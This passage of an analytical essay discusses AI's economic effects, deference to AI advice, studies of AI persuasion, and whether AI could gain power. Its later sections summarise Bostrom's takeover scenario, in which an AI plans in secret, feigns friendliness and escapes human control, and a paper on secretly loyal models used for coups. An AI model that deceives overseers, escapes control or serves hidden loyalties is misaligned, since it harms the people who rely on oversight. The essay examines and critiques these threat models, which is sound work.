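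Firms may also become less productive before they improve, a pattern economists call a J-curve. Furman told Feng that most firms barely use AI, that perhaps a tenth have gained a great deal, and that some have become less productive because they hired people to work out how to use it and have no results yet. If firms that make up a tenth of the economy became 10 percent more productive and another tenth became 5 percent less productive, productivity across the whole economy would rise only 0.5 percent. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's blog, points out that the costs of the transition are already visible, for instance in memory chip prices.

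Some of AI's most impressive work also has little market value. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture added next to nothing to GDP.

The totals currently fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account best. But a J-curve looks the same as a permanently small effect until it turns upward, and Carollo and colleagues expect most of the change in jobs to lie ahead. Noah Smith gives another reason to expect larger gains. On Noahpinion, he argues that even if AI never becomes much smarter than people, companies can keep building more of it, whereas nobody knows how to increase the number of human minds much. Furman's best guess is that annual productivity growth will rise from 1.5 to about 2.5 percent, well short of the 10 percent some people in Silicon Valley hope for. Even that would be a large increase, because output per hour would double in about 28 years instead of 47.

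### Who gets the money?

When a hospital buys diagnoses from an AI company instead of paying another specialist, the AI company gets only part of what the specialist would have earned. Some goes to chipmakers and electricity suppliers. The hospital may keep some, and patients may get some through lower bills. The AI company can keep a large share only if the hospital can't switch to a cheaper system.

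Anthropic's results show that such a company can take in a lot of income and keep none of it. Its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). It still had an operating loss of $567 million, so it spent about $1.03 for every dollar it took in. The company mainly blamed expensive short-term computing contracts. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on notes that investors can convert into shares.

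That revenue is growing very fast but is still small compared with what human workers earn. At $17 billion a quarter, Anthropic would take in $68 billion a year worldwide. Furman's figures imply a US GDP of about $34 trillion. If workers receive about 60 percent of that, the share Autor and Thompson give as typical for rich countries, Anthropic's annual revenue would equal about a third of one percent of American labour income.

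Cheap open models, which anyone can download and run, limit what the leading companies can charge. Carollo and colleagues report that in the first half of 2026, fewer than 6 percent of consumers who used AI, and a similarly small share of businesses, used open models or the platforms associated with them. But they were gaining quickly among heavy users who choose models by price. By November, Airbnb and DoorDash were among the American companies using Chinese open models, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026).

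Open models are some months behind the best ones, so a leading company can charge a high price only for work that open models can't yet do. The cost of a given level of ability also falls quickly. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods make models three times as efficient each year. If prices fell at the same rate, work that costs $9 today would cost $3 next year and $1 the year after. Customers would then get most of the benefit, and AI companies would have to keep spending on new models to have anything scarce to sell. Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, calculate that the five largest US technology firms invested $380 billion in 2025 and warn that these firms risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow to match the investment.

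Investors are betting that the profits will come. Seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT launched, according to Furman. Many people own a few of these shares through a pension, but the richest tenth of American households own most of the stock, so a shift of income from wages to profits would mainly benefit them.

To spread such profits more widely, Autor and Thompson propose "universal basic capital", which would give everyone a share in productive assets from birth. They prefer it to a universal basic income because people would own the assets and wouldn't depend on politicians to keep approving payments. But shares in AI companies would pay little if open models pushed prices down to cost. People would then gain mainly as customers, and those who had lost their wages could afford to buy the least.

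## How does superior knowledge influence what people believe and decide?

Besides changing jobs and wages, AI systems influence people who ask them for advice. Most of these people don't know the subject well enough to check the answer, so they have to decide whether to trust the adviser, as they do with a doctor or a lawyer.

### How a layperson can choose an expert

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a novice who hears two experts disagree and knows too little to settle the question. He lists five kinds of evidence the novice could use:

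1. the arguments each expert gives
2. how many other experts agree with each
3. what qualified people think of the two experts, including their credentials
4. the experts' interests and biases
5. their track records

A novice usually can't follow the technical steps of an argument, but Goldman thinks they can still notice when one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't. He puts less weight on quick, smooth replies, because a trained debater can give those without knowing more. A language model replies quickly and smoothly whether or not its answer is correct, so speed and smoothness are almost useless for judging an AI's expertise.

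Agreement between experts is worth less than it seems if they don't think independently. Goldman shows this with probabilities. Suppose adviser X believes a claim H, and then adviser Y does too. The novice should multiply the odds on H by

P(X believes H | H true) ÷ P(X believes H | H false)

and then by

P(Y believes H | X believes H, H true) ÷ P(Y believes H | X believes H, H false).

If advisers X and Y are each right 80 percent of the time and hypothesis H starts at even odds, X's support for H raises its probability to 80 percent. If Y independently reaches the same view, the probability rises to 94 percent. If Y merely repeats X, Y's opinion adds no evidence and the probability stays at 80 percent. A second copy of the same AI model is therefore a poor second opinion, and even another company's model may share its mistakes.

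People can judge AI systems by benchmark scores much as they judge human experts by credentials. But the company selling the model often publishes the scores, so a novice should give more weight to outside evaluators.

The interests behind an AI's answers are harder to judge than those behind a human expert's. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of those with nonprofit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. Readers of those studies could look up the funder. People who use a chatbot can find out who owns it, but they usually can't see all the instructions the owner has given it. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, so clumsily that users noticed.

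Goldman suggests that track records may be the novice's best evidence, because anyone can check some expert claims later. Today only a specialist can say whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone in the city will be able to see for themselves. Checking track records works better for AI than for most human experts, because researchers can put thousands of questions to the same model, as the forecasting contests do. But companies replace their models every few months, and a good record in mathematics is weak evidence that a model gives good marriage advice. Some advice never gets a clear test, because someone who leaves a job on a chatbot's recommendation, for example, won't find out how staying would have turned out.

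### Does being right more often deserve deference?

In 2025 the philosopher Rico Hauswald argued that some AI systems with a track record of being right more often than their users could count as "artificial epistemic authorities", meaning sources in a much better position to know than the people using them. That would not settle whether users should adopt such a system's answers in place of their own judgment, a policy philosophers call preemption.

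There is a simple argument for preemption. Suppose that on yes-or-no questions the system is right 90 percent of the time and the user 70 percent, and that their mistakes are independent. They disagree on

0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 34 percent

of questions, and the system is right in 0.27 ÷ 0.34, or about 79 percent, of those disagreements. A user who always sticks to their own view is right 70 percent of the time, and one who always defers is right 90 percent of the time. Overruling the system helps only if the user can tell which disagreements belong to the other 21 percent.

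Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, thinks users should defer by default to AI systems that meet certain conditions, though he thinks few current systems do. Even then, users should hold back if the question lies outside the field in which the system has proved reliable, there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, an equally reliable source disagrees, or they know something the system probably didn't consider. For example, a doctor whose patient has just mentioned a trip to a malarial region shouldn't accept a diagnosis made without that fact. Lange worries that people will assume an accurate system has already considered everything, especially as it shows no hesitation or self-doubt.

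Lange's exceptions are easier for a doctor to use than for a patient, who may not know which facts matter. For someone who knows nothing about the subject, his policy will often amount to preemption.

In *Experts or Authorities?* (2024), Andrea Ferrario, Alessandro Facchini and Alberto Termine argue that accuracy doesn't make a system an expert, because expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that AI systems lack. They allow AI only a weak form of authority in certain contexts, according to *New Publication*, a summary from the Zurich ethics institute IBME. In *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* (2025), Mizrahi objects that a language model can't take responsibility for its output.

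These objections don't change the arithmetic. A patient choosing between two diagnoses wants the one more likely to be right, and people trust thermometers even though thermometers don't understand heat. But the 90 percent in the example is an average over past questions. If a system gets its answers without understanding the subject, its record may not predict how well it will handle an unusual case. An AI system's lack of responsibility also matters in practice, since a doctor can lose her licence for careless advice.

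### How far AI can change people's minds

AI can change people's opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues, 707 in all, with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

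The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. One version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions by 8.6 points and a later version by 11.8. A month after one of the experiments, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than one point. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points. Telling the model to use facts and evidence was the most effective of the eight strategies the researchers tried. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

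The more persuasive models and instructions tended to produce less accurate claims. Overall, 81 percent of the claims were mostly accurate. When the researchers told the later version of GPT-4o to use information, 62 percent of its claims were mostly accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. They estimate that a system designed in every way for persuasion would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30 percent of them inaccurate.

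The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. Perhaps a model that has to produce many facts for one side runs out of good ones.

### AI against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with people who are good at persuasion. They recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. The researchers also recruited professional fundraisers, known as canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 fundraising conversations in their careers. All the discussions were in writing, and participants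 weren't told whether their partner was a person or an AI.

| Persuader | Change in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | about 13 |

In the coaching, the debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. Afterwards they made more claims and were more persuasive, but the improvement in persuasiveness could have been due to chance.

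The debaters took a minute and a half to write each message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than the coached debaters. The AI's advantage in these conversations therefore seems to come from having many relevant facts available and writing them down quickly, rather than from a special talent for argument.

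However, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants thought the persuader had made things up. This is a serious problem for Goldman's first kind of evidence, because people were responding to what looked like superior knowledge without being able to tell whether it was real.

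Five to ten months later, among those who answered again, AI's effect had faded from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The results also come from written conversations between strangers. A friend, a family doctor, or someone who can talk instead of type may be much harder for AI to beat.

AI can also get people to act. In a fundraising test for Save the Children, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and AI raised it by about 21. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found that a conversation with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by about 13 percentage points in one experiment and 20 in another. Providing information about the issue was the best strategy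 for changing attitudes, but it produced the fewest signatures of the eight strategies they tried. AI mostly changed the attitudes of people who didn't yet support the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. Wide knowledge may therefore help AI change minds more than it helps AI get supporters to act.

### Persuasion in everyday use

All these people were paid to have the conversation. In everyday use, AI can advise only people who want advice, and many do. Hackenburg and colleagues note in their study of expert persuaders that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week. Aaron Chatterji and colleagues estimated in 2025 that practical guidance, including tutoring and how-to advice, made up nearly 30% of ChatGPT use.

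Politics comes up much less often. Anthropic analysed 250,000 American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, a few weeks before the midterm elections. About 0.5 percent concerned elections or voting, and users asked for a voting recommendation in only about 25 conversations, or 0.01 percent.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a company could change people's political views by having its chatbot raise a topic itself. They built a chatbot with the usual features, which 3,160 Americans used for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation in which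 an AI openly tried to persuade them.

The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on the policy, these shifts would be about 1 and 21 percentage points, and the 1-point estimate could easily be chance. Four in ten people in the first group never saw the topic mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. Those who did see it usually got a couple of sentences. People in the first group also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

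The researchers chose an issue on which few Americans have firm views, so the effect might be even smaller on abortion or immigration. But they changed only the chatbot's instructions, and a company could train a model to be more persuasive.

I find the result reassuring about secret political campaigns by chatbot, but less so about subjects on which people want advice. Someone who asks a chatbot which pension to choose has already started the conversation and will probably read a long, detailed answer, so their situation is closer to the open conversation than to the hidden one.

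### When the advice helps

The same persuasive ability can correct false beliefs. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which answered their specific reasons. Their belief fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine such trials in which the average reduction was 0.45 standard deviations. Detailed knowledge of the evidence helps, because few people can answer every point a believer raises about the collapse of the World Trade Center. But in 2026 Costello and colleagues showed that AI can also talk people into conspiracy theories, and the outcome depends on what its operators tell it to do.

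AI may matter most to people who have no expert to ask. For them, it is better compared with a web search or a guess than with a specialist. In 2025 OpenAI and the Kenyan company Penda Health reported on nearly 40,000 visits to clinics in Nairobi. Clinicians who had an AI system checking their decisions made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it. OpenAI had an interest in the result, and the study didn't show that patients recovered better.

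Those patients still saw a clinician. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford tested what happens without one, giving 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems. The study's 2024 models named a relevant condition in about 95 percent of cases when given the full description. People who consulted those models named one in at most about 35 percent of cases, no better than people who used a search engine or any other method they chose. Some left out important details, and some didn't pick the right suggestion from the model's answer. How much a layperson benefits from a model's knowledge therefore depends on how well they communicate with it, though newer models may ask better questions.

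### Losing the skill

People who rely on good advice may also stop practising. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń, Yuichi Mori and colleagues looked for signs of this at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to mark possible growths on the screen during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. They counted how often doctors working without the AI found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The doctors did so in 28.4 percent of 795 patients in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients in the three months after.

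Such a drop in so short a time would be worrying if the doctors had lost skill, but the study compared two periods, and other things may have changed between them, such as the mix of patients or the doctors' workload. One possible sign of such a change is that doctors using AI in the second period found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients. AI usually raises detection, so we would expect more than the original 28.4 percent if nothing else had changed. The study also covered only 19 doctors, and the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

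A randomised experiment in a Turkish high school gives firmer evidence, though about learners rather than experts. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues let some of nearly a thousand students practise mathematics with GPT-4. These students did 48 percent better on the practice problems than students without it, but 17 percent worse in a later exam taken without AI. Another group used a version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers. They did even better in practice, and about as well in the exam as students who had practised without AI. The harm therefore came from how the students used the AI, and better design could largely prevent it.

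Lange hopes that experts who look for reasons to overrule an AI system will keep their skills. A doctor who forms her own opinion before seeing the system's might keep her skills, but this seems less likely for one who spends the day approving its suggestions.

### Losing shared knowledge

Each person who learns less may also leave less for everyone else to learn from. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar turned this concern into a mathematical model in 2026. It works like this:

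1. To make a good decision, people need general knowledge, which everyone shares, and knowledge of their own situation. A farmer needs to know how a plant disease spreads and also what her field is like. Each kind makes the other more useful.
2. When people make an effort to learn about their own situation, they also add a little to the general stock, for instance by describing a solution online.
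3. They get hardly any reward for that contribution, so they make less effort than would be best for everyone.
4. An AI system now gives accurate advice about each person's situation. People decide better straight away and make less effort to learn.
5. The general stock gets fewer contributions while some of it goes out of date, so it shrinks.
6. With less general knowledge to build on, making an effort brings people less benefit, and they cut back again.

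If people's effort responds strongly enough to these incentives and the AI's advice is accurate enough, the stock of general knowledge eventually disappears. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), a critique of the model, calls this a low-knowledge equilibrium. More accurate AI makes people better off up to a point, beyond which it can make them worse off.

A simple example shows why the sixth step matters. Suppose a tenth of the general stock goes out of date each year and new contributions exactly replace it. If AI halves the contributions and they then stay constant, the stock gradually levels off at half its old size. If contributions are instead always proportional to the stock, halving the rate makes the stock shrink by 5 percent a year, so it halves about every 14 years and never levels off.

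Some evidence supports the fifth step. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found in 2024 that activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers publicly answer one another's questions, fell by about 25 percent within six months of ChatGPT's launch, compared with similar sites where ChatGPT was less available or less useful. The number of good posts fell, as did the number of poor ones. But programmers also share knowledge in other ways, such as publishing code, so a decline on one site doesn't show that the whole stock of shared knowledge is shrinking.

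*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* objects, among other things, that the model assumes AI can't produce general knowledge itself. The mathematical results of 2026 show that this assumption is clearly false in at least one field, where AI could contribute more knowledge than people stop contributing. The assumption is safer in farming, where someone still has to notice an unfamiliar disease before any system can learn about it.

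Another objection is that the model's worst outcome depends on how strongly people's effort responds to better advice, which nobody has measured. The Turkish students learned less when the AI gave them answers, but they had little reason to care about the practice problems for their own sake. A farmer whose income depends on her crop may react differently.

In the model, regulators might also help by making AI advice less accurate, but according to the critique this is politically unrealistic. Few patients would accept a worse diagnosis today so that doctors will know more in twenty years. Collecting and checking more of what people learn would be easier to defend, and in the model it always makes people better off. A hospital could start by recording cases where its doctors overruled the AI and turned out to be right.

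## Could the lead in knowledge become power over governments and rivals?

A chatbot that changes a voter's mind has influence, but it can't make a government do anything. Power in the stronger sense means getting one's way when others object. Bostrom made the best-known case that an AI system could acquire this kind of power. It would need what he calls a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology and other areas big enough to let it dominate the whole world.

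### Bostrom's argument

The usual comparison is with the atomic bomb. The United States tested one in July 1945 and the Soviet Union in August 1949, so for four years only the United States had the weapon. That probably wasn't enough to dominate the world, because the Americans had few bombs at first and the Soviet Union had just survived the loss of a large part of its territory and army. The Americans didn't try, and instead proposed international control of atomic energy. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, the plan collapsed when Stalin recognised that the West could easily outvote his side.

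Bostrom thinks many of the things that hold people back would not hold back an AI. Few people would bet everything they own on a 50-50 chance of doubling it, because losing everything would hurt them far more than a second fortune would help. A system that simply wants as much of something as possible would accept a 51 percent chance of doubling what it has and a 49 percent chance of losing it all, because the bet's expected value is 1.02 times what it has now. If it wins, the result could be what Bostrom's *Superintelligence* calls a singleton, a world order with only one effective agency at the highest level of decision-making. The argument depends on the system having such a goal, which no company would deliberately give it.

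*Superintelligence 8*, a reading guide to the book, divides Bostrom's takeover scenario into four stages:

1. Researchers build an AI that becomes increasingly useful for improving itself.
2. The AI does most of the work of improving itself, which sets off an intelligence explosion.
3. It makes a long-term plan in secret, pretends to be friendly and, if necessary, escapes from human control.
4. It carries out the plan openly, perhaps killing people at the start to remove opposition.

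### What each step needs besides knowledge

To get from the second stage to the fourth, an AI would have to turn what it knows into things it can use against people who resist. It might discover things that others don't know, earn money, persuade people or gain access to physical resources such as factories and weapons.

*Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* suggests practical questions about any such route, including who could take it, what materials it requires, how long it would take and what could counter it. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium or plutonium, and biological weapons require a laboratory, but cyberweapons require only a computer. Time matters too, since an employee who controlled a powerful AI system for a few hours could do much less with it than a government that controlled it for years.

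| Step | What it needs besides knowledge | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| A discovery nobody else has | Secrecy, and time to use it | A rival makes the same discovery, or the target repairs the weakness |
| Money | Customers or capital, and an account in somebody's name | Competitors, or a court that freezes the account |
| Persuasion | People who are willing to listen | Distrust, or advisers on the other side |
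| Physical means | Materials, machines, and people or robots to run them | Owners, workers and armies that refuse |

Making money is easier than using it to gain control. A trader who knows more than everyone else can profit by buying underpriced assets, but each purchase raises the price, which limits the profit. Persuasion works best on people who have chosen to have the conversation, and few of them command military forces.

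Critics object most strongly to the physical step. Bostrom imagined an AI that designs microscopic factories and secretly spreads them around the world. In Understanding AI, Lee applies his point about trial and error to this plan. He expects it to take years and require extremely expensive machinery, and he thinks people won't help unless they understand what they are doing and why. He also thinks that armed forces and weapons makers, who know most about making weapons, are unlikely to share that knowledge with a rogue AI. Lee is probably right that the plan would take years, at least for a technology that doesn't exist yet. He is less convincing when he says people won't help without knowing the purpose, since a supplier who machines a metal part often doesn't know what the customer will use it for.

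Computer attacks avoid most of these obstacles. They need few materials, and the same knowledge works against every system that has the same weakness.

### One leader or many?

An AI could turn a discovery into lasting power more easily if no rival was close behind. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on the blog Overcoming Bias whether a single project could get far ahead of the rest of the world. Yudkowsky argued that it could. He pointed out that human and chimpanzee brains are similar in design, yet humans can do far more. A few good ideas about how to build a mind might therefore make it much more capable, and an AI that applied them to itself would find the next ones faster. He thought this could begin with a small team and take perhaps weeks or even hours.

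Hanson looked at economic history instead. Growth sped up enormously with farming and again with industry, but no single village or factory took over the world either time. He argued that most progress consists of many small improvements by many people, which spread through trade, copying and leaks. He also thought that a mind's power comes mainly from how much useful knowledge it contains, and less from clever design, and that no project could produce all that knowledge by itself.

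A simple formula shows why speed matters so much to this dispute. If the leader is L days ahead and the ability of AI systems doubles every d days, the leader's systems are

2^(L/d)

times as capable as the follower's. A 90-day lead is worth about 19 percent if ability doubles once a year. It is worth a factor of two if ability doubles every 90 days, and a factor of 86 if it doubles every two weeks. Yudkowsky's prediction therefore doesn't need a long lead, only very fast growth. Writing in 2016, Sotala also considered it plausible, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, that AI systems could become dominant within days or weeks.

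In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) questioned whether a single system would take the lead. A company that wants contracts translated or chips designed can buy a service for each job. Drexler expected AI to develop as a large collection of such services, including some that develop new ones. Together they could do anything a superintelligence could, but none would need long-term goals of its own, and people would decide which to use and for what.

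### How these pictures compare with 2026

So far, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are close together at the front, and their order depends on the month and the test. Artificial Analysis placed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on its general index in October 2026, while Anthropic's Fable 5.2 had the best score for mergeable code in November. The year's major discoveries are also divided between companies. Anthropic's Claude produced the Riemann proof, and OpenAI's Astra produced the spanning-tree algorithm. Chinese developers give away models that are only some months behind.

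Public rankings leave out the models that companies keep for themselves, so a company could have a large lead that the rankings don't show. On 5 December, however, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that each had separately found weaknesses in widely used encryption while testing unreleased models. At least in that field, both companies' private models could do the same kind of work, so neither company had that ability to itself.

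Hanson's side of the debate has done better so far. Huge companies spent years and billions of dollars building AI, and they needed a large share of everything people had written, which fits his emphasis on knowledge. But Yudkowsky was right that one fairly simple design could learn almost any subject. He could also reply that the decisive stage hasn't begun, because people still direct most AI research. METR's assessment of Anthropic found faster growth than before, but much slower than a doubling every two weeks, although Anthropic redacted much of the evidence.

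As in Drexler's picture, customers buy AI as thousands of separate products, for jobs from diagnosis to forecasting, but many of these products run on the same few general models. The number of services is therefore less reassuring. If a model has a hidden fault, every service that depends on it has the fault too, and a customer who switches services may not escape it.

### A small group with AI

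Besides the danger of an AI with its own plan, people could use an obedient AI to take over. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, April 2025) argues that leaders of AI companies, heads of state or military officials could do this even in an established democracy. The paper is concerned with systems that surpass the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategy and cyberattack.

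They first argue that even dictators need soldiers to follow orders and civil servants to process paperwork, and any of these people can refuse. The hardliners who tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991 failed partly because commanders would not storm the Russian parliament. A leader with AI systems and robots that do soldiers' and civil servants' jobs would not need anyone's consent.

Secrecy also becomes easier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each person who knows about a plot has a 1 percent chance of exposing it. A plot that needs 100 people stays secret with a probability of

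0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37 percent,

but one that needs five people stays secret 95 percent of the time.

The second risk is a secret loyalty. A few insiders could train a model to serve them while it appears to serve everyone, and the model could then spread through government and the armed forces. If AI systems build their own successors, they might pass the loyalty on. The third risk is exclusive access, in which senior officials or company leaders keep the strongest AI abilities to themselves and use them to gain power until they can stage a coup.

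The main reply is that no such group has the necessary means yet. Armies still consist mostly of people, and a model can plan an operation but can't guard a television station. Competition between developers also helps, because a government that buys from several independent companies is harder to capture through one secretly loyal model. Davidson and colleagues recommend buying from several companies, along with audits for secret loyalties and rules against misuse. This reply is strong in 2026 but becomes weaker as armies automate, and they may buy the machines well before anyone knows how to audit them reliably. A plotter who wanted to do without human helpers would also have to trust the AI completely, and it might take power for itself.

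### Losing influence without a coup

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that AI could lead to disaster without a plot or a dominant machine. They argue that companies and governments serve people's interests partly because they need people. An employer has to keep workers, and a government has to collect taxes and recruit soldiers. Organisations that replace people with cheaper AI gain an advantage over those that don't. But once they all do it, people provide little that institutions need, and nothing forces those institutions to keep serving people's interests. Losses of economic and political power also reinforce each other, since companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to change the law.

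In 2023, individual income and payroll taxes provided about 85 percent of US federal revenue. A government that instead raised most of its money from a few AI companies would have good reason to listen to those companies first. Some political scientists see this pattern in oil states, whose rulers can pay for an army without taxing their citizens much. Norway is an exception because it was already a stable democracy when it found oil.

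Norway also suggests the main reply to Kulveit and colleagues, which is that people who still have votes and property can write rules to protect their share before they lose their bargaining power. That loss would be slow enough to notice, and people could use their own AI advisers to spot it and respond. But this works only if they can agree to act. A company that keeps its human staff for the good of society may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a country may fear falling behind its rivals in the same way. There is little sign so far that people are losing bargaining power, since employers still need experienced staff and taxes on wages still fund most of government, but these are also the things that would change last.

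### Secret findings about encryption

In late 2026, knowledge that AI companies held privately did influence governments. The encryption that protects bank payments and private messages relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time. If an AI finds that one of these problems is easier than people thought, it has made a mathematical discovery that could also be used as a weapon. Governments were already planning to switch to "post-quantum" encryption, which should withstand attacks by future quantum computers. Two sets of findings then became public within days of each other, and many people confused them.

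Anthropic published the first set on 30 November. An unreleased Claude model had found a theoretical attack on some of the mathematics behind the new encryption, and results that strengthened the case for related systems. Anthropic had shown the work to outside cryptographers two weeks earlier. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that, against the current US standards, the new attack would take vastly more computing than the best known attacks, which are already far beyond anyone's reach. It would also need a large quantum computer. The group expected others to improve the attack and advised organisations to continue the switch.

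NIST (2026), the US standards agency, said on 3 December that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It still urged organisations to switch to them faster, citing rapid advances in quantum computing and in "SI" (super intelligence), the US government's term for AI.

The other findings remain secret. On 2 December three US agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but that the NSA told the operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch. According to *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), Apple, Amazon, Google and Microsoft were among eight companies that urged organisations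 to switch as soon as possible.

Britain's cybersecurity agency cleared up part of the confusion the next day. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery was new, valid and separate from Anthropic's published research (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The agency had learned of it from the Americans through classified channels. Two days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said in their joint statement that they had told the US government promptly and would not publish their methods. They added that the weaknesses don't affect the post-quantum standards.

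| | Anthropic's published results | The secret findings |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the details | Anyone who wants them | The companies that found them and the US government, with others briefed to an unknown extent |
| Who has assessed them | Outside cryptographers and NIST | Government agencies, which have not published their reasons |
| What an outsider can check | The proofs, which a computer can verify, and the panel's reasoning | Only whether the official accounts agree |

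Agreement between officials is some evidence, but Goldman's warning about advisers who repeat one another applies here. Britain's agency got its information from the Americans and didn't say whether it had tested the discovery itself. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that his company had been briefed and that the matter was a big deal, but that he couldn't give all the details. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, observes that NIST's stated confidence seems to cover only the published work. He understands that the experts who know the rest are sworn to secrecy. Other specialists tried to infer the answer from the wording of official guidance, and their advice ranged from urgent alarm to calm.

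In response to the findings, Anthropic and OpenAI moved the deadline for switching their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027, and the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. Governments' responses varied. Britain kept its existing timetable, which requires the most important systems to switch by the end of 2030.

### Who gained power?

Power over the research seems to have moved from the companies to the government. On 6 December Reuters reported, citing two unnamed people, that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused AI research on cryptography at the NSA's request. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026) reports that the NSA was also considering requiring researchers to hold security clearances and to give the agency a first look at any significant finding. Two days later the NSA denied that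 it was slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). Altman sided with the government, calling code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and saying that government should make this kind of decision.

If the report is right, an agency asked three of the world's most capable AI companies to stop a line of research, and they stopped. This is evidence that greater knowledge does not automatically bring power over a government, which has courts, contracts and police. The report also fits Davidson and colleagues' concern about exclusive access, because a first look would give one agency knowledge that nobody outside could evaluate. The NSA both breaks other countries' codes and protects American ones, so it would have reasons both to keep some weaknesses secret and to have them repaired.

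A pause could also let rivals catch up. One of Reuters' sources said that it had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and noted that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If both figures are right, and Chinese researchers kept working on the problem, the pause used up about two-thirds of the lead in this field. Soghoian told Reuters that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that large companies and independent experts also insist that the controls would harm national security. The case for secrecy is strongest for a short period, while organisations replace the weak encryption, because after that secrecy gives less protection and keeps more knowledge from defenders.

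### Knowing better and having the right to decide

Even if an AI system, or a company that owns one, knew best, that alone would not mean others should obey it. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund replies to any expert who claims the right to rule: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know that her neighbour should stop smoking, but she has no right to take away his cigarettes.

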